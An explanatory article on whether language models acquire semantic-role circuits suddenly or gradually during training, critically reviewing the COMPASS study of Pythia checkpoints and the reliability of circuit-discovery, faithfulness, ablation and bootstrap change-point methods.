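# Gradual or sudden: how language models acquire semantic structure during training

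## Semantic structure, circuits and the two accounts of learning

As language models learn to predict text, they come to represent part of its meaning, such as who did what to whom, which words belong together, and which value a name refers to. Researchers have traced several of these abilities to small groups of components inside the model, but they agree much less about how those groups form. Some mechanisms seem to appear within a short stretch of training, with little sign of them beforehand, while others seem to develop over most of the run. Researchers don't yet know which pattern holds for meaning, as opposed to simpler skills such as copying, or whether larger models need compact mechanisms at all.

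### Training and checkpoints

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Trott's *How a model got its weights* uses the prompt "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a good model gives "sugar" a high probability. The loss measures the error on that one prediction and equals −log P("sugar" | prompt). It is close to zero when the model gives the true token a probability near 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

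A model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, typically start at random values. At each step, the training program runs a batch of text through the model, averages the loss over all the tokens, and shifts the weights slightly to lower that average. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step, and researchers need checkpoints to study how a mechanism formed.

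In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released a family of open models for this purpose, all trained on the same English text in the same order. Every Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, while other well-known families of the time had between one and thirty. The original models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), and *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) uses a version of the suite that goes down to 14 million. Each run lasts 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in all. The checkpoints are from step 0, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every thousandth step to the end. Eleven of the 154 therefore fall within the first 0.4% of training.

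The Pythia checkpoints are close together at the very start of training but sparser just after, which is a problem for studying the induction head, the standard example of a mechanism that forms suddenly. This component finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts what followed it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put its formation at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models where researchers first observed it. Pythia models pass through that range between about step 1,200 and step 2,400, with only one checkpoint, at step 2,000.

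The learning rate also changes during the same stretch of training. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that it rises during a warm-up of 1,430 steps, 1% of the run, and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The peak comes at about 3 billion tokens. A sudden change near that point may be partly due to the schedule as well as to the mechanism.

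With only one run, researchers also cannot tell whether a pattern would recur across runs or is an accident of the starting weights. Biderman and colleagues trained one run for each model, after estimating that 25 would cost around 10 million dollars. Later releases added more runs for the smaller models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists ten seeds for the 14-million-parameter model.

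### Inside a transformer

Pythia models, like nearly all current language models, are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this design in a way that later work on circuits builds on. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then reads the current vector at a position and adds its own result to it. The running total is the residual stream. After L layers it equals

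h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector, a_k is what the attention heads in layer k add, and m_k is what that layer's MLP adds. A final matrix, the readout, converts the finished vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because everything enters by addition, researchers can ask how much any one component contributed. The components also have no other way to communicate: a head in layer 2 affects an MLP in layer 9 only through what it left in the stream.

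Attention heads move information between positions. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them. An MLP processes each position separately, and Barez and colleagues describe MLPs as often transforming features or retrieving facts. Elhage and colleagues note that a model with no attention can at best reproduce statistics about pairs of adjacent words, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". To register that the courier delivered the package, a model needs attention to carry information from one word to another.

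### What counts as semantic structure

A semantic role is the part a phrase plays in an event. After "The courier delivered the package to the", a fitting next word is "office", which is the Goal of the delivery. If "with the" replaces "to the", a fitting word is "truck", which is the Instrument. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) used this example in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, where they followed the mechanisms behind such completions through training.

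Roles differ from syntax, the grammatical form of a sentence. "With the truck" and "with Mary" share a form, but the truck is a means and Mary is a companion. Conversely, "give the book to Mary" and "give Mary the book" differ in form, but Mary receives the book in both.

Several other kinds of semantic structure have served as test cases:

- word classes, such as whether a noun names an animal;
- sentiment, meaning whether a passage is favourable or hostile;
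- number, as in "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb should be "are";
- binding, where a text gives Anna room 12 and Ben room 30 and the model must later produce the right room for Ben.

Whether a noun refers to one key or several is a matter of meaning, but making the verb agree with it in number is a matter of grammar. Researchers use number agreement anyway because it is easy to score and separates structure from word statistics fairly well. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the word just before the verb is "cabinet", which by itself favours "is".

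Word statistics could explain almost any correct answer a language model gives. An n-gram model, the simplest kind of language model, predicts the next word only by counting which words followed the same n − 1 words in a body of text. Trott describes a study in which Tyler Chang and co-authors compared the predictions of models with about 124 million parameters to n-gram predictions at each checkpoint. The models came closest to plain word frequencies around step 1,000, later to word pairs, and then to sequences of three, four and five words, in that order. So a model early in training may complete a sentence correctly without having learned anything that should be called meaning. This is a concern for semantic-role prompts, because "with the" makes tools more likely whatever event came before. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of semantic structure, so researchers turned to what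 happens inside the models.

### Circuits, ablation and probes

A circuit is a small set of attention heads and MLPs, with the connections between them, that carries out a task. To find one, researchers treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges, and look for the smallest part that can do the task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how to test a proposed circuit with a sentence that begins "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The researchers run the model on this sentence but replace the signal on every edge outside the circuit with the signal from a second sentence, in which Mary gives the drink and the answer is "John". If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces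 the full model's behaviour nearly alone. Such circuits often include less than 5% of a model's edges.

In ablation, researchers remove or replace a component's output and see what the model loses. This shows whether the model needs a circuit, which it may not, even when faithfulness shows that the circuit is enough for the task. When Trott and a co-author ablated heads that help to tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word such as "lamb", performance fell but did not collapse, especially in larger models. Trott attributes this to redundancy, since other heads can do some of the same work.

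Probing takes much less work. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's internal activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's uses and shortcomings. If a probe can tell from the activations alone whether a subject is singular or plural, the information is present, but the model does not necessarily use it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) gives two reasons for caution: the information may be a by-product that no later component reads, or a powerful probe may be computing the property itself.

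A model can contain a lot of information that it doesn't use. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to report one of about 50 candidate values. On the trials the model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) cites experiments in which erasing properties that a probe could read left the model's behaviour unchanged.

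Even a gap of this kind does not necessarily mean that information was lost before the model computed its scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that always gives its highest score to the same answer, while its score for another candidate perfectly predicts the correct one. A probe would be right every time that model's output was wrong, even though the scores still contained the information. Probes can therefore show when information appears during training, but only an intervention can show when the model starts to use it.

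### Two accounts and four measurements

The two accounts describe how change is spread over a training run. Let q(t) be a measurement of the model at step t in a run that ends at step T. There is a phase transition in q if most of the difference between q(0) and q(T) arises within an interval that is short compared with T, with slower change before and after. There is gradual refinement if q keeps changing over much of the run and no short interval accounts for most of the change. These definitions do not specify how short the interval must be. A measurement that rises, crashes and recovers fits neither definition.

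More trouble comes from the choice of q. Studies that appear to disagree have often measured different things.

| What may change | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Training loss | The average error over all tokens in ordinary text |
| Behaviour on a task | How often, or by what margin, the model prefers the right answer |
| The circuit's structure | Which nodes and edges belong to the circuit, and how far they overlap from one checkpoint to the next |
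| The model's reliance on the circuit | How much performance the circuit reproduces alone, or how much the model loses under ablation |

We can infer little about the other rows from a smooth loss curve. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops by 3. The average loss falls by only 0.003, too little to notice on a plot. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kangaslahti and co-authors that found abrupt gains in particular skills under a smooth overall curve, visible only after the researchers split the loss by type of example.

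A model's internal representations can also change before its behaviour does. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at training step 1,000 the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", and it preferred "is" as the next word. When they passed the same internal vector through the finished model's readout, the preference flipped to "are". The model already encoded something useful about number that its own readout, still in training, did not express, so dating the ability by the model's answers would put it too late. Aljaafari and colleagues report circuits whose structure changed smoothly while the model's dependence on them fluctuated.

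The term "phase transition" does not distinguish between these measurements. It comes from physics, where it describes changes such as freezing, in which a substance takes on new properties at a definite temperature. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) stays fairly close to that sense, but replaces temperature with the training step of a Pythia model. Most uses are looser. Kendiukhov applies the term to "emergent abilities", which small models lack and large ones have, so the same term covers both a comparison between models and a change within one training run.

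In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after step 65,000, when models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on tasks whose terms were common in the training text. But when the largest model was tested on multiplication with four worked examples in the prompt, the gap between common and rare terms grew fairly steadily over six evenly spaced checkpoints, measuring 13, 29, 47, 58, 72 and 76 points.

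If the mechanisms behind meaning form in a few short periods of training, researchers who want to understand or steer a model can concentrate on those periods, but if the mechanisms develop gradually, they would have to follow the whole run. Much circuit analysis is also limited to small models because of the compute it requires, and a circuit found in a small model is a poor guide to a large model that does the same task differently.

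## How a circuit is followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

To follow a circuit through training, researchers have to find it again at every checkpoint and decide whether it is still the same circuit. Aljaafari and colleagues do this with COMPASS (Compositional Predicate–Argument Semantic Structure). Their conclusions about gradual learning depend on how COMPASS defines its measurements, some of which don't measure quite what their names suggest.

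### The prompt pairs

COMPASS starts from pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in the phrase marking the role. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" calls for a Goal, and "The courier delivered the package with the" calls for an Instrument. Any difference in how the model processes the two sentences must therefore come from the role-marking phrase.

A program generates the pairs from templates and word lists. Each role has its own list of answers, with tools for Instrument, places for Location and people for Beneficiary. The prompts need not make much sense, and one published example begins "The driver sent the wall to the". Every word from the lists must be a single token, and the two role-marking phrases must have the same number of tokens, so "to the" can pair with "about the" but not with "at". The positions in the two prompts must line up because later steps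 subtract the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on the other, position by position.

A filter then keeps only the pairs for which the model's top prediction is the intended word in both sentences. For Pythia-1B, the paper reports 4,740 remaining pairs across eight roles, but its counts for the individual roles add up to 6,316.

The filter ensures there is a behaviour to explain, but it must use a trained model, because an untrained one would get almost none of these prompts right. The trained model therefore scores 100% on the surviving pairs by construction, while the earliest checkpoints score close to zero.

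The filter also doesn't rule out models that rely on word statistics, since a model could pass it just by predicting a tool after "with the" and a place after "to the".

### Scoring the edges

The next step is to estimate how much each edge contributes to the right answer. COMPASS measures the error as the loss on the target word. The direct approach would be to rerun the model with one edge carrying the signal from the other prompt, measure the change in loss, and repeat this for every edge. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that this takes two runs of the model per edge per example. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, count 10,009 edges in Pythia-1B, so 1,000 prompt pairs would take about 20 million runs at each checkpoint.

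COMPASS instead uses edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effects of all edges together:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every component.
2. For each source component u, subtract its output on the original prompt from its output on the other prompt. Call the difference Δ_u.
3. Mix the token vectors of the two prompts in five proportions, ending with the original prompt. For each mixture, compute the gradient of the loss at the input of each destination component v, meaning how fast the loss would change if that input moved slightly. Call the average of the five gradients ḡ_v.
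4. Multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results.

In symbols,

S(u→v) = Δ_u · ḡ_v, with ḡ_v = (1/5) × [g_v(x_1) + … + g_v(x_5)],

where x_k = x_other + (k/5)(x_original − x_other), and g_v(x_k) is the gradient at v for the kth mixture.

Suppose that a component's output has only two entries. On the original prompt it is (0.8, 0.2) and on the other prompt (0.2, 0.5), so Δ_u = (−0.6, 0.3). Let the five gradients at the destination be (−0.5, 0.2), (−0.9, 0.4), (−1.0, 0.3), (−0.5, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.0). Their average is (−0.6, 0.2), and the score is

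(−0.6)(−0.6) + (0.3)(0.2) = 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42.

So EAP-IG estimates that swapping the signal on this edge would raise the loss by 0.42, which would cut the probability of the right word by about a third.

Averaging matters because the gradient at the original prompt can be misleadingly small. When a model is confident, slightly changing one component hardly affects its answer, even if removing the component's signal entirely would change it. In the example, the last gradient alone would have given a score of only 0.06.

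EAP-IG can also be inaccurate, because it gives all five gradients equal weight even when the source's output moves in unequal steps. If nearly all the movement happened in the last step, 0.06 would be the better estimate. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) corrects this by multiplying each gradient by the distance the output moves at that step. In the paper's tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, circuits found with the corrected method agreed across samples of prompts at least as well as those from EAP-IG.

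### From scores to a circuit

COMPASS divides each score by the sum of all absolute scores in the model and keeps the 200 edges with the largest absolute values. These edges form the circuit for that role at that checkpoint. Makou and colleagues count them as about 2% of Pythia-1B's edges, though the share is smaller if each attention head's separate inputs count as separate edges. Because COMPASS ranks edges by absolute value, the circuit can include edges that push the model away from the right answer.

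The mass of a node is the sum of the absolute scores on the edges that touch it. If a circuit has edges A→B with score 0.5, B→C with 0.3 and A→C with 0.2, the masses are 0.7 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C. B's share is 0.8 out of a total of 2.0, or 40%. Aljaafari and colleagues measure how concentrated a circuit is by the combined share of its 20 heaviest nodes. The total covers only the selected circuit, and at the end of training every circuit had fewer than 40 active nodes, so the top 20 were more than half of them. A high share is therefore weak evidence of how much of the whole model's computation those nodes perform.

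Faithfulness compares the circuit's accuracy with the full model's:

faithfulness = [M(circuit) − M(nothing)] / [M(full model) − M(nothing)].

M(circuit) is the accuracy when every edge outside the circuit is set to zero, and M(nothing) is the accuracy when all edges are. If the full model gets 80% right, the circuit 65% and the model with no active edges 5%, faithfulness is (65 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 0.8.

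COMPASS compares circuits at two checkpoints using the Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. For example, {A, B, C, D, E} and {A, B, C, D, F} share four of six items, so their overlap is 0.67. A circuit counts as consolidated at the first step where its 20 heaviest nodes keep an overlap of at least 0.6 (at least 15 shared nodes) for two checkpoints in a row.

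A high overlap between two circuits is easier to reach than it sounds, because most of their nodes come from a small fixed set. Pythia-1B has 18 nodes that are not attention heads: one MLP in each of its 16 layers, plus the model's input and output. In the published diagrams of the final circuits, these make up 14 to 16 of the 18 to 22 nodes. Two lists that shared 15 of them would reach an overlap of 0.6 even if every attention head had changed.

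The spacing of checkpoints also makes early consolidation likely. At step 8, early in warm-up, Pythia's learning rate is less than 1% of its peak. Checkpoints around then are nearly the same model, so their top-20 lists should look alike whether or not a circuit has formed. An appendix to the paper adds the stricter condition that consolidation must come after the change-point described below, but most of the consolidation times reported for the main roles in Pythia-1B come before the change-point.

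The change-point is meant to detect a sudden shift. COMPASS plots a measurement, either faithfulness or the top-20 share, against the training step. It then splits the checkpoints into an earlier and a later group, fits a straight line to each by least squares, and looks for the split with the smallest total error. If a measurement is 0.2 at three checkpoints and 0.8 at the next three, the best split is between the third and fourth checkpoints. If it rises evenly throughout, every split fits equally well, but the procedure still returns one.

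Aljaafari and colleagues use a bootstrap to measure how precisely they can locate the change-point. They draw checkpoints at random with replacement, refit the lines, and repeat this 1,000 times. The interval that holds the middle 95% of the estimated change-points is narrow if the estimates are close together. The researchers interpret wide intervals as evidence of gradual change. But noisy measurements and widely spaced checkpoints also widen the interval, so it can be wide even when the change was sudden.

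### What counts as indispensable

Aljaafari and colleagues also identify when the model comes to depend on a circuit, which they call indispensability. The paper's definitions of this all concern the effect of ablating the circuit, but they are inconsistent and differ in strictness. In the method section, indispensability means causal necessity, so ablating the circuit must reduce performance. In an appendix, the drop must be statistically significant and last for at least two further checkpoints. In the results, it must exceed a threshold of the mean plus one standard deviation.

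The paper's algorithm and list of settings use a different criterion, under which a circuit becomes indispensable when M(circuit) is lower than M(full model) at two or more consecutive checkpoints. This compares the circuit alone with the whole model, without removing the circuit from the model. It therefore detects when the circuit is insufficient, meaning that it cannot do everything the model does.

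The invented cases below show how far apart the two tests are. The full model gets 80% right in each.

| Circuit | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the model without it | Does the model need it? | Does it meet the algorithm's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the whole task, with no backup | 80% | 10% | Yes | No |
| Does the whole task, but other components can take over | 80% | 78% | Hardly | No |
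| Does part of the task, with no backup | 50% | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Has nothing to do with the task | 5% | 80% | No | Yes |

The algorithm's rule counts an irrelevant circuit as indispensable and rejects one that does the whole task. Nearly any 200 edges will do worse on their own than a trained model with thousands of edges, so a circuit could meet the rule almost as soon as the model had learned anything. The paper does not make clear which test produced the published dates. If it was the algorithm's rule, the dates are very weak evidence of when the model came to rely on its circuits.

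Faithfulness can't show whether a circuit is indispensable, although the method section describes it as a measure of this. It is also measured by running the circuit alone, which can only show whether the circuit is enough. Removing any 200 edges from a model may do some damage, so a more convincing test would remove the circuit, then remove random sets of 200 edges, and check whether removing the circuit does more damage.

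### Untrained networks and small denominators

Any method that keeps the top 200 edges returns 200 edges even at step 0, when the weights are random. The untrained model gives the target word a tiny probability after either prompt, and no edge affects the loss much, but some edges still affect it more than others. Dividing each score by the total hides how weak all the scores are, because the resulting shares look the same whether the edges together change the loss by 5 or by 0.0005.

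*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is about this kind of false positive. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The 2025 paper describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights. A probe trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could predict to some extent whether each was favourable. The paper lists circuit discovery among the other methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes running the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights and reporting only results that go beyond those from the random copy.

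Researchers who study training already have an untrained copy of the model in the step-0 checkpoint. A compact circuit at the end of training is more informative if the circuit at step 0 was much less compact. Several random initialisations would be better than one, since a single untrained model may be unusual.

The faithfulness ratio has a different problem early in training, when the full model barely beats the baseline and the denominator is close to zero. A few lucky guesses can then make a circuit look far better than the model it came from. If the full model gets four of 1,000 prompts right, the baseline two and the circuit seven, faithfulness is 5/2, or 2.5. Aljaafari and colleagues report a value of about 2.45 for Instrument at step 0, which may reflect the same problem.

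Wu and colleagues found the same effect across individual prompts when they studied subject–verb agreement in a trained model, GPT-2 small. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of the ratio from its ideal value of 1. For one prompt, it was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges but rose to around 80 with a larger circuit, although adding edges should help. The worst scores tended to come from prompts where the full model's effect was near zero. Those prompts tended to have smaller gaps when Wu and colleagues measured the difference between circuit and model without dividing. A large swing in faithfulness between early checkpoints therefore need not mean that the circuit's output has changed much. Reporting the accuracies alongside the ratio would make this visible.

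### How reliable EAP-IG circuits are

Even in a fully trained model, different runs of circuit discovery can return different circuits. To measure how much the result depends on the choice of prompts, Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They randomly resampled the prompts 100 times for each of three tasks and reran the whole discovery procedure each time. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

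Part of this instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, the simpler method that EAP-IG builds on, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

These figures don't apply directly to COMPASS. It judges consolidation by nodes, which are far fewer than edges and so more likely to recur, and it can use the same prompts at every checkpoint. But its bootstrap resamples checkpoints rather than prompts, so its confidence intervals don't include the variation that Méloux and colleagues found.

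Evidence is mixed on whether rewording prompts changes the circuit. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 between circuits when they paraphrased the prompts. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each prompt, while Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets. If Wu and colleagues are right, separate circuits for Instrument and Location could partly reflect the difference in wording between "with the" and "in the".

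Aljaafari and colleagues checked for this by replacing "with the" with "using the" or "by the", and "in the" with "at the" or "near the". In the final Pythia-1B model, faithfulness rose by 0.021 for Instrument and fell by 0.053 for Location. The share of mass in the top 20 nodes changed by less than 0.03. The faithfulness results suggest that the original circuits still work on the new wording. The top-20 result is weaker evidence than the paper claims, because two circuits can be equally concentrated in entirely different nodes.

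The settings of the method can matter more than the prompts. Méloux and colleagues changed how EAP-IG combined scores and what it substituted for the original signals, and found an overlap of only 0.086 between the resulting circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model on a task about choosing a later year. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of published settings, using the task in which a model must work out that John gave the drink to Mary. Of these, 7,561 yielded a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

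That figure makes the methods look worse than they are, because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and a pair at those extremes could share at most 0.1%. COMPASS always keeps 200 edges, so its circuits are all the same size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and used each to describe which layers performed the computation, the descriptions disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the methods do detect something real about the model, though two reasonable analysts could still describe it differently.

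Different circuits may also do the same job. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. They used ACDC, a slower method that tests edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. The circuits for common and rare words had different edges, but each worked on the other's prompts. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

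In Mahale's study, by contrast, the circuits differed in function as well as structure. But Mahale varied the method as well as the prompts. Makou and colleagues varied the prompts and kept one method, which is closer to the situation in COMPASS. Their result means that a changing list of edges may not indicate a changing mechanism. Some of the apparent gradual refinement between checkpoints could come from the method selecting different edges that work equally well.

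Makou and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the top-scoring edges form a working circuit. EAP-IG scores edges independently, so the best 200 may not connect into complete paths from input to output. On the copying task, in models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. The ACDC circuit they used to choose settings for Pythia-1B contained 9.4% of the model's edges, or about 940. COMPASS keeps 200 edges, for a different task, and its circuits score much higher on faithfulness in the final model. Those scores are worth checking with a second method because they contrast with the results on the copying task.

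Many circuits can explain the same behaviour even without approximation or noise. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and many reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For larger models, Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping only the edges that most runs select. Doing this at each checkpoint would show how much of the apparent change in the circuit comes from training and how much from the method.

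## What happened to semantic-role circuits over training

Aljaafari and colleagues ran COMPASS on three Pythia models, with 14 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and on Llama 3.2 1B for comparison. They studied eight semantic roles. The main four are Beneficiary ("for the student"), Instrument, Location and Time, and an appendix covers Goal, Path, Source and Topic. They released the paper in November 2025, revised it in January 2026 and published it in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. The figures in the published abstract match those in the revision.

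All versions conclude that role circuits emerge gradually, without phase transitions. But many of the supporting numbers changed between November and January, and some are inconsistent within a single version.

### The finished circuits

According to the revision, the 20 heaviest nodes in each of Pythia-1B's main circuits hold 89–92% of the attribution mass at the end of training. This is less concentrated than it sounds, because each circuit has only 31–36 nodes, and the top 20 would hold 56–65% even if the mass were spread evenly.

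The share of the top five nodes is better evidence that the selected circuits have a core. In the first version it was 39–49%, about three times what an even spread would give.

Aljaafari and colleagues describe the circuits as specialised, with little overlap between roles. The diagrams in the paper's first version, which show only the strongest edges, don't fit that description well. The Instrument and Location circuits have 20 nodes each, of which four are attention heads. Pythia-1B has only 18 nodes that are not attention heads, and each circuit includes 16 of them, so the two must share at least 14. They also share one head in layer 12 and one in layer 14. That makes at least 16 shared nodes out of at most 24, an overlap of 0.67. COMPASS uses an overlap of 0.6 as its standard for matching circuits between checkpoints, so Instrument and Location would count as one circuit by that standard.

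### How the circuits changed

Three measurements of structure change fairly smoothly in the published curves: the number of nodes, the share of the top 20, and the edge density. Edge density is the number of edges divided by the number possible, or E / [V(V − 1)] for a circuit with E edges and V nodes. In the revision, the circuits began with 29–54 nodes and ended with 31–36. Aljaafari and colleagues describe this as shrinking, though a circuit that began with 29 nodes must have grown.

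These three curves are much less independent than they look. COMPASS always keeps 200 edges, so density depends almost entirely on the number of nodes. In the first version, Beneficiary's density rose from 0.09 to 0.14. With 48 nodes, 200 edges give a density of 200/(48 × 47), or 0.09, and with 38 nodes they give 200/(38 × 37), or 0.14. The rise in density is therefore roughly equivalent to a fall from 48 nodes to 38. The share of the top 20 also tends to rise as nodes drop out, because 20 nodes are then a larger fraction of those that remain.

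Faithfulness followed a very different pattern. In the first version, the score for the Time circuit began near 2.0, fell sharply during training and partly recovered. The score for Instrument peaked at step 0, then fell and settled at a lower level. Aljaafari and colleagues interpret such swings as a dissociation between structure and function, in which a circuit is in place but the model makes little use of it for a while.

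The earliest swings are poor evidence of this because the faithfulness ratio is unreliable when the model can barely do the task. The sharp drop for Time later in training is harder to dismiss, since by then the model should be measurably able to do the task. But the ratio can fall either because the circuit got worse or because the full model got better, and only the raw accuracies would show which happened.

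#### Beneficiary at three checkpoints

Aljaafari and colleagues drew each circuit's strongest edges at steps 32, 71,000 and 143,000. At step 32, when the model had seen about 67 million tokens, the diagrams for the eight roles had 15 to 23 nodes each, and most included several attention heads from the first layer. The researchers call this an exploratory stage, but one would expect roughly the same result from any method that must return 200 edges from a nearly random network.

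At step 71,000, halfway through the run, Beneficiary's diagram had 21 nodes, seven of them attention heads. At the end it had 22 nodes, six of them attention heads: one each in layers 1, 6, 12 and 14, and two in layer 15, the last layer. Since no role had more than 23 nodes at step 32, the diagram can have shrunk by at most one node between then and the end of the run. Any real development must therefore have been a change in which components the circuit included and how strongly they were connected.

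In the first version, the beneficiary circuit ended with more nodes than the circuit for any other role. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that the model needs several parallel routes to separate the beneficiary sense of "for" from its other senses. This is a guess based on the circuit's shape, and their ablation results give it little support, because removing the circuit never reduced performance enough to meet their threshold for indispensability.

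The first version also contradicts itself on Beneficiary's faithfulness, which increases steadily in one passage but crashes early and then recovers in another. The circuit consolidates at step 2,000 in the first version and at step 50,000 in the revision, although a caption in the revision still puts consolidation for all roles within about 2,000 steps. The later step could support treating Beneficiary as the model case of gradual refinement, but the earlier one would put consolidation within the first 1.4% of training.

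### The case for gradual refinement

The researchers argue that the structural curves are smooth and that the change-point procedure can't locate their bends with any precision. The first version gives the following estimates for attribution concentration in Pythia-1B, which was trained for 143,000 steps.

| Role | Change-point (step) | 95% interval (steps) | Upper end as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
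| Beneficiary | 512 | 32–10,000 | 7% |
| Instrument | 512 | 8–71,000 | 50% |
| Location | 512 | 8–7,000 | 5% |
| Time | 7,000 | 32–50,000 | 35% |
| Goal | 128 | 128–7,000 | 5% |
| Path | 1,000 | 8–10,000 | 7% |
| Source | 1,000 | 8–10,000 | 7% |
| Topic | 1,000 | 8–10,000 | 7% |

Aljaafari and colleagues argue that intervals spanning several orders of magnitude are far too wide for a discrete transition. They contrast this with grokking, in which a small model that has memorised its training data abruptly starts to generalise. They attribute the width to the smoothness of the curves, not to noise in the method.

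Their explanation is that training strengthens whichever pathways currently give good predictions, while the architecture and the optimiser gradually concentrate the computation in fewer components. If so, a model could complete the prompts correctly quite early, and training could still reorganise the underlying computation for most of the run.

### What a wide interval can show

A wide interval means that the procedure could not locate a break, but there may still have been one. All eight intervals in the table include steps 1,200 to 2,400, when Pythia models pass through the token range in which researchers first saw induction heads form suddenly. The intervals are therefore compatible with a role circuit forming just as suddenly during those steps.

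The intervals are also wide only on a logarithmic scale. Location's interval runs from step 8 to step 7,000, a factor of almost 900, but covers only the first 5% of training. Six of the eight roles have intervals that end within the first 7%, and only those for Instrument and Time reach far into training. If a phase transition is a change confined to a short part of training, these results fit an early transition at least as well as refinement over 143,000 steps.

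The concentration curve also doesn't look like gradual refinement. In the first version, the share of the top 20 nodes reaches about 0.90 by step 1,000, or 0.7% of the run, and ends at 0.90–0.94. Either most of the change happened in those first 1,000 steps, or the share started close to 0.90 and changed very little. A fast early rise wouldn't be a textbook phase transition either, since there would be hardly any slow period before it.

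#### Resampling checkpoints

The bootstrap can produce a wide interval even from an instant jump. Suppose researchers measure a model at 14 checkpoints: steps 0, 8, 32, 64, 128, 512 and 1,000, and seven later ones. The measurement is 0.2 up to step 512 and 0.8 from step 1,000 on, with no noise, so the right place to split the data is after step 512.

Each redraw picks 14 checkpoints with replacement, so it leaves some out. About 35% of redraws omit step 512, which moves the best split to an earlier checkpoint. About 12% omit both 512 and 128, which moves the split to step 64 or earlier. The 95% interval must therefore extend from step 512 back to step 64 or earlier, even though the jump was instantaneous and the data were perfect.

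The example explains why the intervals can start low, but not why they can end at 10,000 or 71,000. Those upper ends must come from noise or from real change later in training, and the interval alone can't separate the two.

A more general objection to this kind of bootstrap comes from *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap* (Seijo and Sen, 2011), a study of data that jump from one level to another at an unknown point. Seijo and Sen found strong theoretical and simulation evidence that redrawing pairs of measurements, as COMPASS does, fails to give valid confidence intervals for the location of the jump. The usual bootstrap reuses the original measurement points exactly, with gaps and repeats, while the true distribution of those points is continuous. They did get valid intervals when they drew new points from a smoothed version of the distribution and added resampled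 errors to the fitted curve.

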